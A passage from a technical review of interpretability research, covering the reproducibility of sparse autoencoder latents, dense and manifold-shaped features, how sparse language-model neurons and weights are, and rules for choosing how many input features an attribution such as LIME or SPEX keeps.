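About 8,550 latents in the reference SAE were stable, so the bound would allow 70% of them to be false. Lowering the bound to 1% of the stable latents would require a pool of about 3.5 million candidates.

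The figure of 50,000 is an assumption, because an SAE can put a latent in any direction and so has no fixed list of candidates. Any count of possible latents depends on the matching threshold, as does whether two runs have "selected the same latent".

Even with a known p, the bound would not cover the main risk, which is that training favours the same wrong latents each time. It excludes this case by assuming that the method selects no false candidate more often than an average one, so that false candidates pass the cut-off mainly by luck. But SAE latents almost never match by luck. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a value of 0.7 is nearly 16 standard deviations from zero. When Lim and colleagues rotated one of their dictionaries at random, none of its latents matched a latent in the other.

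Stability selection also draws a new half-sample of the data for each run, while Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues changed only the random start, so we cannot tell from their results which latents depend on the particular training texts. With a billion tokens, sampling error is probably small for most latents, since one that fires on 0.18% of tokens has about 1.8 million examples. Training on a different kind of text could matter more than resampling the same kind. Lim and colleagues also point out that using the same data order in every run probably makes the runs easier to match.

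### A dictionary built from reproducible latents

Stability selection combines many runs into one set of variables, and Gerasimov and colleagues tried something similar with SAEs. They pooled the latents of several runs, dropped any latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared. They then built new SAEs with 16,384 latents from the pool and trained them briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

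The SAE built from the most reproducible latents explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights. On standard tests, the SAE with the most reproducible latents was slightly better than an ordinary SAE at detecting labelled concepts with a single latent (67.3% against 65.6%), and its latents had better descriptions. It was slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier detects.

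A few source SAEs were enough to fill most of the new dictionary with stable latents. In one run, every selected latent started with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, but some fell below this during the extra training. Less reproducible directions apparently help the reconstruction, so an SAE that trains freely tends to relearn some of them.

Pooling makes a dictionary less dependent on one random start, but it does not help choose k, because all the source SAEs used k = 64. If 64 is too low and every run learns the same mixed latents, those latents will be among the first to enter the new dictionary.

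### Agreement that was there from the start

Runs can also agree because they began in the same place. Archetypal SAEs (Fel et al., 2025) build each latent's direction as a weighted average of cluster centres in the activation data, with at most a small deviation. Fel and colleagues reported that these SAEs were much more stable than ordinary ones and attributed this to the constraint.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, show that the stability came from the starting point. The clustering always gave the same centres, and each latent began at one of them, so the decoders of any two runs were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung tested the constraint and the shared start separately, using activations from Pythia 160M and from an image model. They measured the average cosine distance between matched latents, which is zero for identical dictionaries:

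| SAE | Distance, Pythia 160M | Distance, image model | Variance explained, Pythia 160M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.200 | 0.433 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.243 | 76% |
| Archetypal without the constraint, shared start | 0.112 | 0.068 | 91% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.112 | 0.068 | 91% |

Removing the constraint made the runs more similar, and an ordinary SAE with the same start did equally well. A separate test on Pythia 160M used archetypal SAEs with different random starts. The distance between their runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while it fell to 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

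Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish between stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, and stabilisation, which is movement from different starting points towards the same solution. Only stabilisation shows that the data and the training objective determine the latents. They recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, because if it starts at zero, the runs never had to converge. Runs that do converge may still converge on mixed latents.

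### Changing the data instead of the start

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million, using the strict matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched latents rose steadily:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents matched | ReLU latents matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
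| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction levelled off much sooner. It was only modestly worse at 5 million tokens than at 500 million, and generally very close at 25 million. An SAE can therefore seem fully trained, judging by its reconstruction error, while most of its latents are still changing. Comparing stability across L0 values at that point would partly measure how quickly each SAE trains.

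The matched shares may even be higher than independent runs would produce. In two of the three examples of matched ReLU latents that Ghosh and colleagues give, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones.

More data does not remove all instability. In GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

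Peng and colleagues varied the kind of data, which is a harder test. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one based on Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across any two collections. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and usually almost none did. The latents that matched tended to be common in both collections, as Peng and colleagues' theory of shared underlying features predicts.

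Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. They raised k from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew, so these directions also persisted across a fourfold change in sparsity. This comparison is more useful for choosing L0 than repeating one setting, since a latent that exists only because k is too low should change when k rises. But the "ab" latent would pass this test at a threshold of 0.7, despite its component for "a". To detect mixing, an analyst would have to measure how much each latent's direction changes as k rises, not just count matches.

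## Are the computations of language models sparse at all?

Synthetic data has a true L0 because researchers decided how many features to make active on each input. Nobody set that number for a language model, so it may not have a true L0. If its activations are not sums of a few separate features, no L0 is correct, and better criteria for choosing one would not help.

### Three claims about sparsity

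The statement that language models are sparse can mean several things:

- **Few active features.** On any one input, most features have the value zero. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on this.
- **Few weights per computation.** Each unit's value depends on only a few other units, because most of the weights between them are zero or could be set to zero.
- **Few components per behaviour.** A behaviour such as verb agreement depends on a small part of the model. Circuits rely on this.

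A model can be sparse in one sense without being sparse in the others. Suppose a layer takes 1,000 features as input, ten of them active at a time, through weights that are all nonzero. Only ten features contribute on any one input, but understanding how a unit works in general means understanding 1,000 weights. If instead each unit takes input from just four units in the layer below, the weights are sparse, but after ten layers an output can depend on 4¹⁰, or about a million, units, all of which may be active. A model could also recall each country's capital with five neurons, using different ones for each of about 195 countries. Each answer would have a short explanation, but the behaviour as a whole would involve nearly 1,000 neurons.

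The answer can also differ between parts of a model. The residual stream is the main channel between layers, and most neurons sit in blocks that read from it and write back to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because compression is more necessary in the residual stream. Researchers usually train SAEs on the residual stream, so if Linsefors is right, a lack of superposition in the neurons would not show how many features are active where SAEs are usually trained.

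### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Some latents are hardly sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly studied the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In the last layer, about 105 latents were dense, which is under 1% of the dictionary. Because each fires on more than 10% of tokens, together they add at least ten to L0.

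Some researchers suspected that dense latents were artefacts of training and added penalties to get rid of them. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. If training itself produced dense latents, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. Many more appeared when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. Training for longer also didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

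The cause therefore lies in the activations, but some dense latents may still not be features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents also fire together so often that an SAE could find the right subspace but the wrong directions within it.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues looked for such pairs by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, which gives 1 for a perfectly opposed pair. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with some other latent. The quantity that such a pair represents always has some value, so how often either latent counts as active depends on where training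 puts the thresholds.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent:

| Kind | What the latents track | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model's next-token prediction is | Removing some of these directions changed the uncertainty much more than removing random latents' directions |
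| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a first letter |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts firing fairly well in early layers |
| Context | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering shifts the output towards that topic |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

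It makes sense for position to be dense, because a model always has to track how far into a sentence it is to predict the full stop. The entropy latents belong to a larger group that reads directions with little direct effect on which token comes next. This group makes up about 40% of the dense latents in the last layer, though some latents in it had almost no effect on uncertainty.

The context latents are harder to fit into a dictionary of fixed meanings. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with 11 such pairs and had an AI judge decide which latent's examples each output resembled. The judge could not tell in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents may work like registers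 that hold whatever the text is currently about, in which case no single description would fit them even at a perfect L0.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, so the share that reflects real dense features is still unknown.

### Features that fill a curve or a surface

SAEs represent each feature as a direction with a single strength, but some concepts need more than one number. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed in one respect, such as the day of the week. The days formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface, with hue changing around it and lightness also varying. Such curves and surfaces are called manifolds. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the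 "Thursday" tokens, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape in its computations.

For example, suppose such a feature lies on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n latents spaced evenly around the circle. If two neighbouring latents can be active at once, they can reconstruct any point between them exactly. If only one can be active, the SAE has to use the nearest direction, which leaves some error. The table gives the average sum of the latents' values in the first case and the average squared error in the second.

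| Latents on the circle | Total activity with two active | Error with one active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on points from a circle, extra latents help whether sparsity comes from an L1 penalty or from a limit of one active latent. Under an L1 penalty, four latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction, but adding more lowers the total activity, which is what the penalty measures. Under a limit of one active latent, adding more reduces the reconstruction error. Either way, each latent ends up covering a short arc of the circle, which is called tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this when they trained SAEs on a circle with an L1 penalty. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents and levelled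 off only after dozens.

This undermines any count of active features, because the activations don't determine which count is correct. The days of the week could count as one feature (the loop they form), two (the loop's dimensions) or seven (the days). An SAE might use 24 latents for them, with one or two active at a time.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. To test when this happens, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on synthetic data built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. They varied k, the number of active latents, and capture was best near k = 4. At lower k, the SAE broke each manifold into pieces and used the same latents for unrelated manifolds. At higher k, many redundant latents fired at each point,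 which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. So there can be a best sparsity setting even for features that are not single directions, but it depends on the manifolds' dimensions and number.

They also proved that an idealised encoder captures a manifold in k dimensions if the reconstruction is good enough, some k latents span those dimensions, and every two latents in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). This resembles the limit on correlations that guarantees the lasso can find the right variables. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71 if eight of them tile the circle and 0.97 if 24 do. Both values are far above the limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these dictionaries.

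Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with L0 settings of 64, 128 and 256, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so the SAEs had diluted the manifold. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years sharing a last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

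Tiling also complicates two of the criteria for choosing L0. Neighbouring tiles point in similar directions, so they raise the average similarity between latents, and high similarity is meant to be a sign of feature mixing. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why some latents don't reappear in other training runs.

An analyst might therefore count groups of latents instead of single ones. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents with a statistical model that estimates how strongly each pair tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each fires. Latents that jointly span a manifold fire together, while latents that each cover a different part of it rarely do. For nine latents from three known manifolds, this method separated the groups clearly, but comparing the latents' directions did not. The method also found a manifold that nobody had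 been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. But the groups are less distinct when latents respond to parts of several manifolds, and Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround until better tools exist.

### How one common feature can use up a dictionary

Tiling matters for rare features too, because a dictionary has a limited number of latents. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a decision about how many latents nᵢ to give each feature i. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it, the total loss is

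p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

One latent is enough to represent an ordinary feature, so a larger dictionary finds more features, starting with the most common. But more and more latents can tile a manifold, each reducing the loss further. Suppose a manifold is present on half of all tokens, and one more latent would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The average loss across all tokens would fall by 0.0005. A latent for a new feature that removed a loss of 1 but was needed on only one token in 10,000 would reduce the average loss by 0.0001, so minimizing the loss favors adding the latent to the manifold.

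To see what happens at scale, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α) and that n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for instance, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, but so many latents tiled it that a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

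Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models, because nobody has measured α or β. When they replaced the circle and similar shapes with ones whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs did not tile. If real features vary similarly in strength, tiling may waste few latents. The localised latents in Llama show that some tiling occurs, but not how much of a large dictionary it takes up.

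### The part that SAEs do not reconstruct

Even good SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, which researchers sometimes call dark matter. In the GPT-2 experiments with different values of k, this was 10 to 14% of the variance. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether this error was just noise by trying to predict it from the original activation with a linear formula. The formula predicted about half of the error itself and more than 90% of its size. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same texts as smaller ones. The unpredictable half of the error seemed to contain fewer features the SAE had not yet learned, which suggests that enlarging the dictionary would not remove all of it.

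Michaud and colleagues mention two possible causes of missing structure. Activations may contain an enormous number of very rare features, or SAEs may make wrong assumptions about how models represent things.

Rare features alone could leave an SAE with a large error, even if each activation contained only a few features. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, if every feature is an ordinary one and α is 0.5, the error falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of latents. Halving the error takes four times as many latents, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. An SAE of any practical size would then still have a large error.

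There is also some evidence for wrong assumptions. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders that reconstruct the products of pairs of numbers in an activation. Each latent measures the square of the activation's component along a direction, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs one latent instead of two. A latent that combines several such squares can pick out an ellipsoid or a similar curved region. In language models, these combined latents consistently lowered the reconstruction error, and Dooms and colleagues report that multi-dimensional shapes are very common. More flexible latents would probably fit somewhat better anyway, so the improvement does not show how much of the dark matter consists of manifolds.

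### Is there a true L0?

A language model's activations probably have no single true L0. Some quantities always have a value, and a manifold has no natural number of parts. Even ordinary features can be counted only if there is a clear gap between active and inactive ones. Suppose the features on a token have perpendicular directions and strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Counting those at least a tenth as strong as the strongest gives ten features, and lowering the cut-off to a hundredth gives 100. An analyst could defend either number, since the first ten account for 94% of the activation's squared length and the next 90 for another 5%.

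The choice of L0 matters even if L0 has no true value. An SAE with too few active latents mixes features whether or not the exact number of features is well defined. In sweeps on Gemma 2 2B, latents got worse below an L0 of about 200, which is evidence that a certain range of L0 suits that kind of SAE on that model. That range should not include any part of the activation that is always active. Sun and colleagues suggest designing SAEs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces, so that the sparsity setting would apply only to the rest.

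### Few neurons, or hundreds of thousands?

Stronger evidence for sparsity comes from the model's own neurons, which an analyst can study without training a second network. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In an image model, improvements to the architecture made nearly all the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of that model represented broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated concepts.

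Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. The percentages also measure how many jobs each neuron has, not how many neurons are in use. Every neuron in a model could have one clear job, and the model could still need all of them on every token.

In the test described earlier, Tigges and colleagues examined how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses, and found that keeping only the strongest 8% raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. The stronger an activation was, the better a short description predicted it, so the neurons that matter most on a token tend to be the easiest to explain.

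But that model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, and the test left untouched one block that is always on. With this block included, inneratom-ai found that the model had to keep about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% when all of them were ranked together. The same analysis measured how many neurons other models need per token to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss:

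| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22% as the models grew, while the number needed rose twentyfold. Larger models are sparser by share but denser by number. Whether a person can read an explanation depends on the number, and 286,000 neurons are far too many.

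These figures may overstate the number of neurons that matter. The test ranked neurons by how strongly they were active, and ranking them by their effect on the output might have left a smaller set. Larger models also start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows a smaller absolute increase. The loss covers everything a model predicts, whereas one behaviour may need far fewer neurons, such as the 100 or so for subject–verb agreement. Arora and colleagues also found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

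A small set of neurons can be enough to control a behaviour without being the only set involved. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the mechanism was interpretable even though it was spread out. They also show that a neuron can respond to inputs with little in common but have a consistent effect on the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the output "John" more likely.

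Selected neurons are also useful in practice, though they do not capture everything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that the neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

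### Building sparsity into the weights

None of this shows that each neuron depends on only a few weights. Linsefors notes that VPD, a method that divides a model's weights into subcomponents, found fewer working subcomponents in the neuron blocks than there are neurons. This is evidence against those blocks containing a large number of hidden computations, but each subcomponent could still involve many weights.

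In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with most of the weights forced to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that a simple task did not need. The remaining parts were often neurons with recognisable meanings and a small number of connections that people could follow.

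Making the weights sparser made the circuits clearer, but it also made a model of a given size worse at predicting text. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

The loss of capability suggests that ordinary models benefit from having many nonzero weights, although part of the loss may occur because sparse networks are harder to train. A clear circuit in a weight-sparse model is not evidence that an ordinary model performs the task in the same way, since the constraint may have led training to a different mechanism. Analysts who can choose which model to build can use sparse weights to make the mechanism simpler, but those who have to explain an existing model still need to test whether its computation is sparse.

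## How many input features should an attribution keep?

An attribution explains one output at a time, so the right number of inputs to keep can differ between outputs of the same model. A classifier might call one film review negative because of the word "tedious" and another because of faint praise spread over three paragraphs. The usual top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring words regardless of how many the model relied on.

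US law requires lenders that refuse a loan to tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons from a model's attributions. The procedure ranks only notices of one fixed length, so it cannot show that an applicant's case needs a longer one.

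### Where LIME sets the size

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a sparse linear model to a network's behaviour near one input. For a film review, it works as follows:

1. Treat each word as a switch that is either on (present) or off (masked).
2. Draw many random settings of the switches.
3. Run the classifier on each altered review and record its score.
4. Give each altered review a weight that falls as more words are masked, so that the fit concentrates on reviews close to the original.
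5. Follow the lasso path, with the scores as the outcome and the switches as the variables, until K words have entered.
6. Refit those K words by weighted least squares and report their coefficients.

The user picks K in advance, and none of the steps tests whether it suits the review.

Selecting features with the lasso is easier here than in most of statistics, because the analyst creates the data. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) describes LIME's sampling as nearly uniform, so the switches are close to independent even for words that usually occur together. The analyst can also run the classifier more often to reduce chance correlations. But if a review has many relevant words and the analyst can make only a few runs, the lasso can still select irrelevant words early on its path, as it does in regression with independent columns.

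### Ten equal inputs

Suppose a model outputs the average of ten independent inputs with equal variance. An explanation that uses any three of them captures 30% of the variance in the output, so all 120 possible sets of three explain it equally well.

When ten inputs are tied in importance and an explanation can keep only three, random variation in the sample decides which three it keeps. If that variation differs from run to run, each input appears in 30% of the explanations. Stability selection, which keeps the variables that a method selects often, then returns nothing at any cut-off above 50%. If the analyst allows six inputs instead of three, each appears in 60% of the explanations, and a cut-off of 55% keeps all ten.

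It would be easy to blame this instability on noise, but it is a correct sign that the mechanism is dense and that no three inputs are special. Compare a second model that also receives ten inputs but uses only three, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Inputs kept | Variance captured, average of ten | Variance captured, weighted sum of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 66% |
| 2 | 20% | 89% |
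| 3 | 30% | 100% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

An analyst can tell density from noise by running the model on more samples, which reduces instability caused by noise but leaves the ties in the first model. The analyst should also try several explanation sizes. If a classifier reacts to either "tedious" or "dull", one-word explanations will alternate between them, but two-word explanations will settle on both. In the first model, the explanations become stable only when they include all ten inputs.

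### Four rules for the size

The table below compares four kinds of rule on the same two models. For the last row, each input can range from 0 to 1 and currently equals 0.8, and the model answers "yes" if its output is above 0.5.

| Rule | Average of ten | Weighted sum of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep at most four inputs | 4, capturing 40% | 3, capturing 100% |
| Smallest set that captures 95% of the variance | 10 | 3 |
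| Keep an input if it adds more than 5% | 10 | 3 |
| Keep an input if it adds more than 15% | 0 | 2 |
| Smallest set that guarantees the answer "yes" | 7 | 2 |

The limit of four features is based on how much readers can take in. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological studies in which people could hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory but could reason about only four or five interacting ones. Their method finds a linear explanation with at most k features, where the user chooses k. In their illustration, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six facts about the applicant. With k = 2, the explanation gives only income and the ratio of debt to income, and 2% of applicants who match on both would be refused. Because this kind of limit isn't based on the model, readers need to see the explanation's error rate alongside its features.

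Koriche and colleagues also prove how far that error can exceed the linear model's average error on nearby inputs. The ratio is at most

(1 + e^(−σ))^k

where a larger σ keeps the samples closer to the input being explained. The bound arises because the error concerns only samples that fit the explanation, and samples that match the input on all k features become rarer as k grows. With five features, the factor is 32 for uniform samples (σ = 0) and about 1.9 for σ = 2. A longer list therefore has a weaker guarantee unless its linear model also fits better.

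A fidelity target lets the number of features vary instead. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses one to choose sparse autoencoder latents that represent a concept, such as horses, in an image generator. It ranks the latents by how strongly they favour the concept. It then searches for the smallest number, up to 64, that lets a linear classifier locate the concept with at least 95% of the accuracy it achieves with all the latents. The same rule would work for input features such as words or pixels.

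However, a target of 95% of the accuracy reached with all the latents can be too low. If a concept covers only 10% of an image, a classifier that always answers "no" is already 90% accurate. If all the latents together reach 94%, the target is 89.3%, which that classifier meets without using any latents. It would be safer to require 95% of the improvement over always answering "no". High accuracy in locating a concept also does not guarantee control over it. An older method that chose its latents by testing edits on generated images scored 0.96 for removing concepts while preserving the rest, compared with 0.91 for Baker's, though it needed about 9,000 times as much computation to choose them.

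A penalty makes each extra feature pay for itself. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, build one into the training of a network that outputs both a prediction and a set of input features to explain it. During training, the network runs a second time with all other features masked. The loss is

prediction error + λ × (disagreement between the two runs) + ξ × (size of the set)

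A higher ξ gives smaller but less faithful sets of features. Bassan and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and searched over ξ, so they still had to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller set. When ξ approached zero, the sets settled at half of the input. This was probably an artefact, because the scores that select features had barely moved from their random starting values.

The way of masking mattered at least as much. On images of handwritten digits, the sets averaged about five of the 784 pixels when random values replaced the rest, 11 when an adversary could alter the rest slightly, and 186 when the rest became black. On film reviews, the sets covered 50% of the text when random words replaced the rest and 29% when a standard mask token did. Each figure comes from a separately trained network, so the differences do not isolate the effect of masking on one model. The training also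 changes the network being explained, and it lowered accuracy on a large image data set by 4.7%.

The strictest rule is to keep the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take within their allowed ranges. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) builds on a fast method for finding this set in linear models. In the ten-input example, seven inputs at 0.8 keep the average at 0.56 or higher even if the other three fall to zero, whereas six guarantee only 0.48. If all the inputs were 0.6, it would take nine. The size of the set therefore depends partly on how close the case is to the decision boundary, as well as on how many inputs the model uses. The paper also covers models that may decline to answer. Explaining a refusal tends to take more features, because the kept features must hold the score between two thresholds.

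This rule is rarely practical for neural networks. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set, or even one reliably close to it in size, is computationally intractable in general. Sampling makes the search easier but gives up the guarantee. Fernandes and Rocha found that Anchors, a popular sampling method, gave shorter explanations than their own method, but those explanations did not always determine the model's decision. The guarantee also covers combinations of values that may never occur together, so it can require more features than a guarantee limited to realistic inputs would.

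### How sparse are interactions between real inputs?

These rules count features one at a time, but words often matter in combination. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although only the pair is positive. SPEX finds such combinations by writing the model's output as

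f = sum over sets S of F(S) × (−1)^(number of words in S that are masked)

Each coefficient F(S) measures how much the output depends jointly on the words in S. A review of n words has 2ⁿ sets, and SPEX searches for the few with large coefficients. It chooses its masks so that each large coefficient leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, so it doesn't have to test every set.

Kang and colleagues measured fit as the share of variance in the model's output that an explanation predicted under new random masks:

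| Task | Input length | Coefficients found | Fit, SPEX | Fit, LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions about one passage | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

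The fit shows that a modest number of combinations explains much of the behaviour. Kang and colleagues also report that the coefficients they found are a vanishingly small share of all possible ones, but this is weak evidence of sparsity, because even a separate effect for every word in a 1,000-word review would use only 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible coefficients.

SPEX found fewer coefficients in longer reviews, but its fit was also worse, so longer reviews are not necessarily simpler. SPEX may be missing more of their small effects. It sorts coefficients into bins and can identify one only if it dominates its bin, so the number of bins acts as a sparsity setting. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the model has no sparse structure. The unexplained 29% of the variance in the longest reviews could therefore include a dense part.

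In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a set of features had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one member did too. (Single words raise this figure, because dropping the only member leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is almost always among the largest.) ProxySPEX uses this pattern by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs for masked inputs and calculating the coefficients from the trees. It matched the fit of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs of the model. Keeping about 200 coefficients was enough to preserve the fit of the full set from the trees. The lasso on single words stopped improving with more runs, so its poorer fit came from leaving out interactions rather than from too little data.

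Two hundred coefficients are very few compared with all the possible combinations, but far more than the four or five interacting elements people can reason about. It is also unclear whether to count coefficients or the words they involve. When Kang and colleagues studied why GPT-4o mini usually got an altered version of the trolley problem wrong, they found a harmful interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This interaction has a single coefficient, but the reader has to consider four words together to understand it.

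### How many queries does a list need?

Even if a model does rely on only k inputs, finding them takes a minimum number of queries, meaning runs on masked inputs. Karakaya and Ercetin derive it from information theory. Naming k relevant features out of d requires about k log₂(d/k) bits when k is much smaller than d, and each query supplies at most some number of bits, C. The number of queries T must therefore satisfy

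T > (k/C) × log₂(d/k)

If identifying the right features requires more information than the queries provide, the probability of naming exactly those features tends to zero as the problem grows, whatever method the analyst uses.

For a linear model with random noise, each query supplies at most about ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits. Karakaya and Ercetin also treat interactions as noise. In a 300-word review where single words explain 60% of the variance, the signal variance is 1.5 times the noise variance, so each query supplies at most about 0.66 bits. There are about 20 billion ways to choose five words from 300, so identifying the right five takes 34 bits and therefore at least 52 queries. Choosing 50 words takes 191 bits and at least 289 queries. Measuring every word's effect to within a sixteenth of the largest possible effect would take about 1,800 queries. Methods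 that model the interactions could get more information from each query, so these figures are not strict limits for them.

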